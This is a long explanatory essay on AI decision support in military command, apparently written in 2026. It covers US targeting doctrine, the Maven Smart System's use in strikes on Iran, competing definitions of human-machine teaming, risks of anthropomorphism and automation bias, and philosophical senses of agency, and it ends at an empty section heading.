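# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: what agency means when people and AI share command

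## How a headquarters chooses and strikes targets, and what AI does there

Armed forces use the term "human-machine teaming" for work in which people and software depend on each other to finish one task. In a headquarters, the task is usually to decide where to send forces, which plan to follow, or what to strike and with what. The software is an AI decision-support system, which informs the people who have the authority to decide, or ranks or recommends options for them. It picks out vehicles in satellite images, merges reports from many sensors, proposes an aircraft for a strike, and drafts parts of a plan. Weapons that select and attack targets without a person are a separate subject.

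The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built on the data company Palantir's platform. American commanders used it to help strike thousands of targets in Iran in 2026. Officers, lawyers and scholars disagree about whether such software is a teammate or a tool, and about who makes the decision when a person approves a machine's proposal. Those disagreements are hard to follow without knowing roughly how a headquarters works, and most of its procedures are older than the software.

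### The commander, the staff and the plan

Command is the legal authority to direct forces, together with the duty to answer for their use. Command and control is a wider term. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, quote NATO's definition, which covers a commander's authority, responsibilities and activities in directing forces and putting orders into effect. In the American definition they also quote, a "properly designated commander" exercises authority over the forces assigned to a mission. Software can take over some of the activities, but the authority stays with a designated officer.

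In a US joint force, units from several services serve under one joint force commander, whose staff is divided into numbered directorates. The J-2 handles intelligence, the J-3 runs current operations, the J-4 handles supply and the J-5 plans further ahead. The J-9 handles civil affairs and advises on protecting civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how troops may use force. Component commanders lead the air, land and sea forces under the joint force commander.

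These roles come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American targeting manual. The Pentagon released this edition under freedom-of-information law. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists the joint manual as available only to holders of a military access card, so outsiders have to work from the released edition.

Before choosing individual targets, a staff develops courses of action, the candidate plans it presents to the commander. Planners first work out what higher authority wants and what the force may not do. They then draft several courses of action that differ substantially, such as a landing and a blockade. The J-2 describes what the enemy might do in response. The staff tests each plan against those responses in a wargame, compares the results and recommends a plan. The commander picks a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to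 work, and the chosen plan becomes an order. Because the staff has discarded most of the possibilities before the commander chooses, the people who draft the options influence the decision even if they have no authority to make it.

### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the part of this work that selects and ranks targets and matches a response to each. The manual defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander might act against, such as a bridge, a radar, a person, or a computer network. Responses include jamming a radar as well as bombing it. Air Force doctrine holds that a target's importance comes from what it lets the enemy do, not merely from its existence.

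The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe a targeting cycle of six phases, which can overlap. It begins with the commander's guidance, which sets out the objectives, the priorities among kinds of target, the criteria for identifying targets, and who else, if anyone, may validate targets or approve lists. Because the commander can delegate these powers, a general does not necessarily approve every strike personally.

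The next step is target development, in which analysts break enemy systems into their parts. They might divide an air defence network into airfields, early-warning radars, missile sites and command links, then divide an airfield into runways, fuel stores and maintenance areas. They ask how much the enemy depends on each part, how soon its loss would have an effect and how quickly the enemy could repair it. Each promising candidate gets an electronic target folder containing intelligence, planning notes and legal information. For a precision weapon, a certified analyst also measures the aimpoint, a three-dimensional coordinate.

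Two checks follow, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check that the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate and current, for example that a building is used as the target folder describes. In validation, a board or similar body checks that the target serves the commander's objectives and that striking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target can pass validation even if the intelligence in its folder is wrong, but the manual makes vetting optional. Commanders request it for targets with a high risk of mistaken identity or of mixed civilian and military use. The reasoning is that vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. Vetting is meant to clarify the risk, "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", and an unfavourable reply does not bind the commander.

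The manual's reasoning depends on someone being able to tell in advance which targets are risky. A site whose use has changed without anyone noticing will not look risky. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) recounts that the primary school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026 had once been part of a military base.

Validated targets go on the joint target list if there are no restrictions on how to strike them, and on the restricted target list if there are conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions. Component commanders nominate targets from both lists, the staff merges the nominations into one ranked list for a set period, and the joint commander or a delegate approves it. The draft list often has more targets than the force can hit, so the staff draws a cut line where it expects resources to run out.

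The no-strike list is separate from all of these. It is a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The staff has to keep updating it, since it protects only the places somebody has entered. In a reservation recorded in *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, Germany pointed out that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always break the law.

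In the third phase, staffs match a weapon to the target. The main task is weaponeering, which means calculating how much of a given weapon is needed to produce a wanted effect on a given target. Staffs rule out a pairing if it is not feasible, for instance because the target is in a country where the force has no authority to use lethal weapons. They then estimate the effects, including the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. Trained and certified people normally make this collateral damage estimate. The manual warns against reusing any of these estimates in a different situation, because small changes in the target can alter the result.

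In the fourth phase, the commander decides and the components assign forces. In the fifth, units plan their missions in detail and carry them out. In the last phase, combat assessment, the staff works out whether the strike had the intended effect. If it did not, the target may go back on the list, and the cycle starts again with new intelligence.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

All of this takes time, and there isn't always enough before a target must be struck. The doctrine therefore separates deliberate targeting, which prepares strikes in advance, from dynamic targeting, which handles targets that appear or change during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period.

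Staff plan the strike on a deliberate target in advance and may either schedule it for a set hour or hold it on call, leaving the time open. A dynamic target may be one the staff knew about but left off the current list, or one that nobody expected. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate with fixed and dynamic with mobile. A planner can schedule a strike on a moving unit days ahead, and a building can become a dynamic target if a wanted commander walks into it.

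Dynamic targeting compresses the cycle into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. A sensor detects something, analysts determine where and what it is, someone keeps it in view, the staff chooses a weapon and obtains approval, a unit strikes, and the staff checks the result. Italy's reservation to the NATO doctrine places positive identification at the fix step, which may come minutes before the strike in a fast case.

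On paper, the Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general rules of diligence to deliberate and dynamic targets, but analysts may describe a dynamic target in less detail if they have enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. Time-sensitive targets are fleeting or dangerous and need an immediate response. Only the joint commander may classify a target this way, and the commander may accept a higher risk for it. If the expected harm to civilians or the political fallout passes a national threshold, the target is sensitive and the decision must involve higher authority.

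People are under the most pressure in dynamic targeting because the target folder contains little information and the analyst and the lawyer have little time. This is also where a faster machine makes the most difference.

### What the Maven Smart System does at each step

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, gives the fullest description of the system. It draws on public demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents and *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Strictly speaking, "Maven" is a Pentagon programme with many parts, including computer-vision models that recognise objects. The Maven Smart System is the software platform on which officers see and act on those models' output.

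The software addresses two old complaints. One is that sensors collect far more than people can look at. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to examine one day of the company's imagery. The other is that the data sat in systems that did not connect. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said his people spent about 3 per cent of their time on analysis and the rest gathering the data.

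At the find step, and in target development generally, computer-vision models scan satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything they classify as a possible target. Each box has a label, which is the model's guess at what the object is. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing and confirming the labels, and the interface lets them confirm a label quickly.

Fusion is the less visible part but probably matters more in daily work. The platform puts drone video, radar returns, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces on one map. Officers can switch these layers on and off, where they once walked between terminals comparing printouts. According to Manson, US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, fed 179 data sources into its version in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot.

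Next, the software helps match a weapon to the target. When a user selects a detected object, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft, launchers or other assets that could strike it, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Klare adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. By this account, the software contributes to both damage assessment and the next round of target development.

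Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the sequence from detection to strike in March 2026. As he said "left click, right click, left click", an object on the map became a detection and moved into a workflow, where officers weighed courses of action and chose the asset. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the demonstration at some length but mentions no step for vetting, validation or a collateral damage estimate. Those steps may well happen elsewhere on the platform or outside it. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that the video was an "extended Palantir commercial" that left out much of what the system does, and that viewers had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

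In targeting, a "course of action" is a way of hitting one target, specifying the unit, the munition and the direction of attack. Staffs also use the term for something much larger, a plan for an operation.

The newest layer consists of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which Maven's users reach through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. According to CSIS, Palantir's documents list a tool for analysing documents that users upload, a builder for interactive assistants, and a policy library that helps staff decide what intelligence they may share with allies. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections, find patterns over time, help analysts interpret the enemy's intent and help develop courses of action. A 2023 Palantir video showed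 an analyst asking an assistant about the battlefield and getting proposed plans back, but it illustrated planned features. There is no public information on how far staffs now use the models for intent and planning, as opposed to summaries.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which accurate models and directly observed data are lacking. Physical laws govern how long an aircraft needs to reach a grid reference, so a ranking based on that time can be close to right. Predicting what an enemy commander intends is a problem of human interaction, and a language model will answer it just as fluently even though the answer is less likely to be right.

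Anthropic's Claude was the first model from a leading AI company to run on the classified networks involved. CSIS reports that it had powered Maven's language features before the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026. The Pentagon applied that label after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use". *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have also agreed to supply models for classified networks, but CSIS could not establish which of those models, if any, would reach Maven's users.

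On paper, people still do most of the work that carries legal weight. Analysts confirm the labels, intelligence agencies vet targets when a commander asks them to, and a board validates them. Certified staff measure aimpoints and estimate collateral damage, and a lawyer advises. The commander or a delegate approves the list, and a person selects the asset and orders the strike. This arrangement keeps a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve before anyone acts on the system's output. But this describes only the rules, and they allow human review to be limited. Vetting is optional, approval can move down the chain of command, and the detail behind a dynamic target can be thin. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target before a strike order, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would let an outsider confirm whether they do.

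### Scale

During the first 24 hours of the Iran war, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS says is ten times what was possible before the system existed. Defence officials reported more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. The White House counted more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day was far above that average, as one would expect if staffs had prepared many of those targets before the war. None of these sources separates deliberate from dynamic targets, and "help" could mean anything from detecting a target that nobody else had found to displaying a map on which an officer looked up a target already in the folder.

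The counts also measure volume. CSIS asserts that the system speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but its evidence concerns speed and headcount. In one exercise it cites, a cell of roughly 20 people matched a cell of more than 2,000. An unnamed official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. CSIS repeats the claim without giving a measurement to support it.

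The number of Maven users has grown very quickly. It reportedly passed 20,000 in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, put it at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Most of them are probably not choosing targets. The Marine Corps, which opened the system to all its commands in October, has moved its routine situation reports onto it, and officials said about 6 million pages of text pass through it each day. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes its spread into logistics, force readiness and budgeting. All US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, now use it. Stanley said that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, so an officer who wanted to work without it would have trouble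 finding an alternative.

### Where it came from

Militaries fought from a processed picture of the enemy long before Maven. In *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025) trace the practice to the air-power theorists of the 1920s, who hoped to defeat a country by systematically bombing its industry, and to the Vietnam War, when US forces used computers to find supply routes from sensor data collected in the jungles of Laos. The North Vietnamese fooled the sensors easily. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde argue that such systems leave out whatever sensors cannot measure, including why the enemy fights, and that militaries have repeatedly mistaken efficiency at producing targets for progress in the war. Their argument is about targeting as a whole and would apply even to a staff without AI, though AI greatly increases the number of targets produced.

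The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. In 2022 the Pentagon divided the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which built the computer-vision models, and its Chief Digital and AI Office. Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023) reports that the agency's share became a programme of record in November 2023, meaning a formally approved programme with its own place in the budget. The Maven Smart System itself did not yet have that status. Albon's *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (2024) reports that a five-year, $480 million contract extended the system in May 2024 to thousands of users at five combatant commands. A year later the Pentagon raised the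 contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. On 9 March 2026, nine days into the Iran war, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Smart System a programme of record by the end of September and to consolidate its oversight under the Chief Digital and AI Office. The Pentagon renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November, and Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) lists Maven among the programmes it supports. In Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026), experts urged the office to publish more about itself, as it had done under its old name.

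Other armed forces have comparable systems, but less is public about them. Trabucco and Larsen described several as of August 2025. Israel's Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and another Israeli system, Lavender, helps identify suspected combatants. Ukrainian forces use AI platforms that turn sensor and signals data into targeting suggestions and forecasts of supply needs. NATO has a system called FELIX, which Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Denmark draw on. They interviewed Danish and American officers and industry staff, so their accounts of the Israeli and Ukrainian systems are second-hand. The American system is spreading among allies. CSIS counts NATO members among its users, and Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon was working with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with "a few" NATO and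 Asian partners, to understand their needs and help them avoid mistakes it had already made.

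## What makes people and software a team

British and American defence writers use "human-machine teaming" to describe work with systems like Maven, but they disagree on what the phrase covers. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024), a study for the Swiss defence department's technology centre, described a "deep definitional crisis" in the field. Under the loosest definition in use, any officer with effective AI software belongs to a human-machine team, while under the strictest, no armed force had such a team when the study was written.

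### Official and research definitions

The loosest definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) describes human-machine teams as the effective integration of people, AI and robotics into warfighting systems, with the aim of outperforming opponents. *Give us a hand, mate!*, a research review by Patel, Boardman and colleagues, opens with nearly the same wording. This definition requires only that the combination work well, and doesn't specify how the people and the machine relate to each other. To illustrate the problem, Rickli and colleagues describe a drone operator whose software recognises a target. The operator passes the location to an artillery unit, which destroys the target. The case fits the British wording because a person, a robot and an AI model have combined effectively, although the operator may simply have used a good tool.

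Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle's 2024 concept note for the UK Government, *How do human-machine teamed decision-makers, make decisions?*, places decisions on a scale from people alone to machines alone. In the middle, people supply the context, goals and constraints, while machines find patterns and generate recommendations. A headquarters using Maven belongs somewhere in the middle, but Walker and Smeddle do not say where on the scale a team begins.

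Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) distinguish human-machine collaboration from human-machine teaming in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming*. In their usage, collaboration concerns cognitive tasks, above all decisions, while teaming concerns complex tasks in physical space, such as sending an uncrewed aircraft into defended airspace. The most advanced applications combine both. By these definitions, most of what a staff does with Maven is collaboration. The Atlantic Council's *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023) had instead urged the Pentagon to extend "teaming" to software with no physical form, including decision support. Rickli and colleagues also allow a teammate to be an algorithm.

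Kaushal and colleagues also offer a test that doesn't depend on physical form, which is whether a feedback loop between person and machine changes the behaviour of both. Maven seems to pass, because a detection changes what an officer does next and the officer's selection changes what the platform proposes. But the test is easy to pass. A car's navigation system also meets it, because the system changes the driver's route and a wrong turn changes the instructions.

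The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee's review of research for military use, follows Cuevas and colleagues in defining a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The members depend on one another because the task requires them to work together, and the AI system needs some autonomy in how it does its part. *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill and colleagues' review of 76 empirical papers, also requires the machine to have a distinct role or set of tasks.

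Rickli and colleagues adopt the most demanding version, from Berretta and colleagues. It adds roles that shift during the work, two-way communication, shared intentions and awareness of the situation, and trust. By that standard, they place Project Maven between a tool and a collaborator, because its algorithms could not take over tasks from their human overseers or help redistribute them. They assessed software that detects objects in surveillance footage, so their conclusion does not settle how to classify the language models Maven's users have gained since.

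### Tools, automation, subordinates and advisers

The National Academies committee does not count an infantry soldier's gun, helmet and map as teammates, even though the soldier depends on them, because they have no interdependent capabilities and no understanding to share. Kaushal and colleagues also exclude artillery, because its operators can predict what it will do, barring faults and miscalculation, and it generates no information that they must take into account.

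The machine does more under supervisory control, in which a person sets the goals, monitors the system and intervenes when it is not running normally. An analyst who reviews Maven's yellow boxes and corrects the wrong labels is doing roughly this. The corrections may help developers retrain the model later, but during the task the analyst does most of the adjusting.

A commander who delegates a task expects the subordinate to use judgement as well as complete it. Under mission command, the practice of leaving juniors room for initiative, a subordinate can change the method when the situation changes. The UK Ministry of Defence expects commanders to apply the same idea to machines by raising or lowering the level of automation as risks change, but people still assess the risks. A subordinate also answers for how he or she used that initiative, while nobody can hold software to account for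 how it carried out a task.

Using a language model to draft plans is most like consulting a staff officer, who proposes plans for the commander to decide on. A good staff officer also raises things the commander didn't ask about and can be questioned later about the advice. But this relationship need not be a team. The National Academies committee doesn't count people as a team if they each report separately to a superior and get separate orders back. A planning staff becomes a team when, for example, a new intelligence estimate leads the logistics officer to rework the supply plan and warn the operations officer. A commander could consult a planning assistant all day without any coordination of this kind.

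### Four conditions for joint work

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) started from how people coordinate and asked what a machine would need to join in. They set four requirements: an agreement to work together, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. Nobody seems to have tested the 2026 Maven Smart System, or a language-model planning assistant in a headquarters, against these requirements and published the results. Public descriptions and the known behaviour of language models allow a rough assessment.

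A team needs **an agreement to work together**, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. This often unspoken agreement commits each party to pursue shared goals, even when that sets back its own short-term ones. The parties also agree to repair misunderstandings when they find them and to warn the others before dropping out. Drivers on a road have such a compact. A driver rushing somebody to hospital may switch on the hazard lights to show that the usual expectations no longer hold.

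Maven's targeting functions do not meet this condition. Neither the detection models nor the ranking algorithm needs to understand why the commander wants a target struck. Nothing in the public demonstrations suggests that the models alert an analyst when a scene is unlike their training data.

A planning assistant partly meets this standard. It can restate the commander's intent, take on an assigned role, ask about an ambiguous order and point out missing information. But it can produce a false statement with no sign that anything is wrong, and a planner who does not notice the error cannot warn anyone about it. Walker and Smeddle cite a theoretical review which concluded that developers can never eliminate such errors completely.

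Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could take full part in the compacts people make with one another. They imagined later systems joining as a young child or a novice might, taking language literally. Language models have overcome much of this literal-mindedness, but they have made less progress on the danger that automation will mask a growing problem until people have to take over. In the paper's example, an autopilot silently compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing until it reaches its limit, and the crew takes over late and unprepared.

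**Mutual predictability** is necessary because team members can plan their own part only if they can anticipate what the others will do. Maven partly meets this requirement. An officer who knows the criteria Maven uses to rank aircraft and launchers can roughly foresee the order, but it is harder to foresee which objects the vision model will mislabel. Public accounts of Maven describe no function that predicts what a particular officer is about to do.

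The planning assistant also partly meets the condition, but with nearly the opposite strengths. A language model is often good at predicting what a user wants next. Users find the model harder to predict, because the same request can produce different plans and an update can change its behavior. Klein and colleagues had warned that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it may be for the operator to adapt to the system.

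**Directability.** Team members must be able to change one another's actions as priorities change. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) pairs this with observability, the user's ability to see what the machine is doing and will do next. Maven is partly directable. Its menus let a user filter the map, correct a label, list targets by type or reject the proposed aircraft, but changing how the vision model recognises a vehicle requires developers.

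The planning assistant is largely directable, at least from the human side. An officer can tell it in ordinary language to drop the amphibious option and assume that the port is closed. It is less observable. Walker and Smeddle stress that even the people who build neural networks struggle to interpret the steps between input and output, and a fluent explanation from the model may not describe those steps accurately.

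**Common ground** is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep up to date. A common map is not enough to establish it, because the map doesn't show each person what the others have noticed. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on the headquarters' large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether a member of his staff had noticed it, so he telephoned him to make sure.

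Maven puts far more on the shared map, which helps officers build common ground with one another. There is little or no common ground between an officer and the software. The platform holds data about the battlefield, but the public accounts do not describe it tracking what an officer believes, doubts or has overlooked. The planning assistant partly meets the condition, because it can work from the documents and conversation it receives, and a user can check its understanding by asking. It has no access to what the commander said in the corridor unless somebody types it in. *Quenching Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the American research organisation MITRE, treats common ground as something teammates must constantly update. With a planning assistant, the staff must do much of that updating.

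Fluent conversation does not guarantee coordination. The National Academies committee describes experiments in which software filled one place in a three-member crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what its human crewmates needed to know, so they had to ask, which delayed their work on targets. They also began to copy its behaviour, and coordination broke down across the crew. Current models have much better English, but passing on the right fact before anyone asks is a separate skill, and a planning assistant that only answers questions will not show it. The same research found that a synthetic teammate could demonstrate good coordination and subtly coach the people, so having software on the crew does not inherently cause this failure.

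### The case for calling them tools

Some researchers would drop the word "teammate" altogether. The National Academies report sets out the argument of the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and notes that Groom and Nass made similar points in 2007. Shneiderman's case has roughly these steps:

1. Calling software a teammate leads people to expect the help that a good human teammate gives.
2. Designers may be unable to deliver that help.
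3. If they cannot, users will be "misled, deceived, and disappointed".
4. Other names, such as "supertools" or "active appliances", can still promise useful help. They also make clear that the software serves a person's goals and that the person stays in control.
5. Designers should therefore prefer those names.

Technical progress could weaken the second step more than the others. The National Academies committee conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell "substantially short" of what an effective teammate needs, and language models have since closed part of that gap. The fourth step's point about control doesn't depend on how capable the software is, and an officer might most want a reminder of who is in charge when the software is very good.

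The committee replies that a team can be defined by what its members do. Armed forces have long worked with dogs, birds and sea mammals, and a search dog contributes to a rescue even though it holds no rank and does not search as a person would. On this view, team members must have roles and depend on one another, but they need not have equal ability, responsibility or authority. Who controls whom is a separate question from who is on the team. The committee adds that more capable machines need more coordination with people, so designers should study teamwork even if their systems are not yet capable of it.

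This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a teammate must be human or an equal, but a weaker one to Shneiderman, who worries about what users will expect when they hear the word. An engineer can treat "teammate" as a list of functions to build, while a tired officer takes it to describe what the software can already do. The committee partly agrees with him, warning that human-like features in an AI system are misleading.

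Rickli and colleagues object to the functional view for a different reason. They regard teams as social, and think a definition that ignores this would count every advanced tool as a teammate and make the term meaningless. A human-factors specialist they interviewed disagreed, arguing that machines differ too much from people for human teams to be a useful standard. For command, the functional definition seems more workable, provided nobody takes it to imply that machines have authority. Anthony King and Advait Sarkar object separately that talk of teaming with machines leaves out human work.

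### What human-like language does to trust

Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, offers a psychological explanation of how the misunderstanding might arise. He draws on a theory by Epley and colleagues, who identify three causes of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human traits to things that are not human. People know far more about other people than about machines, so they explain machines in human terms. They do so more when they badly need to understand or control something, and when they lack human company. Johnson expects the tendency to be especially strong among soldiers, whose lives may depend on the group and who must work closely with software whose reasoning they cannot follow. Developers also encourage it deliberately, because a system that seems human can gain acceptance and cooperation more easily.

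From there Johnson argues that people confuse speed and accuracy with tactical competence, and so come to trust a statistical output as if it were a judgement. He predicts "social loafing", in which people put less effort into a shared task such as acquiring targets because they assume that the machine is doing it. They may also feel less responsible for the result and blame the machine when something goes wrong. This would happen just as more capable systems leave people with the unexpected cases, which demand more attention.

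The evidence for the military part of this is limited. Johnson relies mostly on civilian research, including work on social robots, and calls much of his discussion speculative. He describes the evidence that anthropomorphism leads to riskier behaviour and accidents as anecdotal, and does not think it justifies a ban on human-like design. The effect of human-like language is also hard to separate from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. An analyst may over-trust a yellow box on a satellite image, which has no human-like features, because the last hundred boxes were right. The UK Ministry of Defence lists familiarity among the sources of trust, along with predictability, context and an understanding of how a system works. Frequent successful use can therefore raise confidence whether or not the software uses human-like language.

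Johnson's argument applies more strongly to the planning assistant, which writes like a competent staff officer. Readers normally take that style as a sign of training and experience, but a language model can write that way even when the content is wrong. Armed forces could test the effect fairly directly by giving officers the same flawed plan in conversational prose and as a plain table, then comparing how many errors they catch in each.

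### Centaurs and minotaurs

People who agree that a headquarters and its software form a team can still disagree about who leads it. The defence analyst Paul Scharre coined the term "centaur warfighting" for teams that combine human judgement with a machine's speed and precision. A centaur has a human head on a horse's body, which implies that people are in charge. *Your Grandfather's Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (Macak and Jensen, 2017) describes how the Pentagon applied the centaur image to several forms of teaming in its "third offset" strategy, a plan to gain an advantage over rivals through new technology. Scharre's example is C-RAM, an automated American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. It can engage without supervision, but doctrine requires a person to authorise each engagement.

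Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect teams in which AI directs people to become common. They call these teams minotaurs, after the monster with a bull's head on a man's body. They reason that software has become good at cognitive work such as ranking targets, while robots still struggle to cross mud or snow, load ordnance or clear a building. They conclude that it is often easier to replace the person who gives instructions than the person who carries them out. Their civilian example is the Amazon warehouse, where algorithms decide what to fetch and from where, and workers could not find the goods without them. They add that faster combat will leave people less time to disagree, and that the advice of a reliable system may eventually acquire "the force of orders".

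Sparrow and Henschke see moral reasons for and against giving machines command over soldiers. A minotaur force might win more battles, lose fewer soldiers and kill fewer of its own by mistake. But a machine cannot respect the people it sends to their deaths or justify its orders to them. They concede that human commanders also use soldiers as means to an end, which makes the objection hard to state precisely, but they still think something is wrong with giving a machine that authority.

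Much of Sparrow and Henschke's argument fits the infantry better than a headquarters, where few tasks are physical. If a staff becomes a minotaur, time pressure and automation bias are more likely causes. Sparrow and Henschke argue that a team is already a minotaur if the person "in the loop" is unlikely to contradict the machine, and they suspect that this is true of C-RAM. They also admit that the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs is overdrawn, and that how a team is classified depends on where one draws its boundary.

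The boundary matters when a staff works through a machine-ranked list. The arrangement is a centaur if we include the commander, who sets the objectives and the priorities among kinds of target. It looks much more like the warehouse if we include only an analyst who confirms detections in the order they arrive, with a few seconds for each. The software determines what the analyst looks at and when, but "command" is too strong a word for its role, because it doesn't need to issue orders and it applies criteria that people wrote. "Direction" seems fair if the analyst has no time to search outside the list.

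The practical test is whether the staff can reorder the list, add targets the software missed and stop work on the list when something looks wrong, and whether they ever do. A low rate of changes could mean that the list was good or that nobody was checking. The Pentagon has not published even that rate for Maven.

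## Three senses of agency and how they come apart

Arguments over who leads a human-machine team often depend on the idea of agency, the capacity to act, but people use the word in at least three senses. Someone who says software has agency may mean only that a strike would have gone differently without it. A listener may take them to mean that the software pursues aims, or even that it shares the commander's authority. Software or a person can have agency in one of these senses and lack it in the others.

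### Influence, goals and authority

A participant has causal influence if removing it or changing what it did, with everything else held fixed, would have changed the outcome. This test is easy to pass. A cloud passes if it hides a vehicle from a drone, and so does a missing entry on the no-strike list. The test also gives odd results when there is a backup. If a sentry would have spotted the vehicle five seconds after the software did, removing the software might change only who noticed it first.

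Goal-directed action requires more. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system with states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and the capacity to act on both. Their example is a small robot that finds cylinders lying on their sides and sets them upright. A system meets this definition if it chooses actions to bring something about and adjusts when circumstances change, even if it has no feelings and little understanding.

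Command confers answerable authority, which is the legal power to make a decision together with the duty to answer for it. Whoever has this authority can give binding orders, and a superior, a court or an inquiry can later demand their reasons and impose a penalty.

Maven's software has sometimes had causal influence and sometimes had none, depending heavily on whether anyone was looking at its output. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book, recounts the software's first deployment, in Somalia at the end of 2017, where special operators found the detection models useless and disconnected them. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, although more than half of the software's detections were still wrong.

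Parts of the software differ in whether they act towards a goal. A detection model turns an image into a label and does nothing further to bring about a result. The algorithm that ranks aircraft for a strike comes closer because it selects among options, but it stops after one calculation. A language model running as an agent can break a task into steps, try a tool and change its approach when the tool fails. This behaviour fits List and Pettit's definition at least as well as their robot's does. The model can meet the definition even if a user gave it the goal, since a soldier's goals often come from somebody else too. However, it may have no stable motivating state beyond its instructions, so it seems right to say only that it is arguably an agent in this sense.

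Downey (2025), in *The alibi of AI*, attributes "operational agency" to targeting software, meaning a purposive logic that turns patterns in past data into predicted threats. This is mostly a claim about influence, because a badly calibrated detector can keep flagging threats without pursuing any goal.

Under present law, software has no answerable authority. Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, points out that legal institutions need human addressees (Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*). No one can commission a program as an officer or court-martial it. The law could change, since companies and states already hold legal duties, but negotiators don't seem to be moving that way. Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, notes that the draft text of the UN expert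 group on autonomous weapons includes measures to promote human responsibility and accountability. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise argues that AI leaves the moral structure governing force unchanged, while extending a long trend, from artillery to stand-off missiles, of separating those who use force from those who suffer it.

People can also have agency in one sense but not another. Staff officers have influence and goals but no authority to choose the plan. A commander who has delegated approval and is asleep keeps the authority but has no direct influence on that night's strikes.

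### The case for distributed agency

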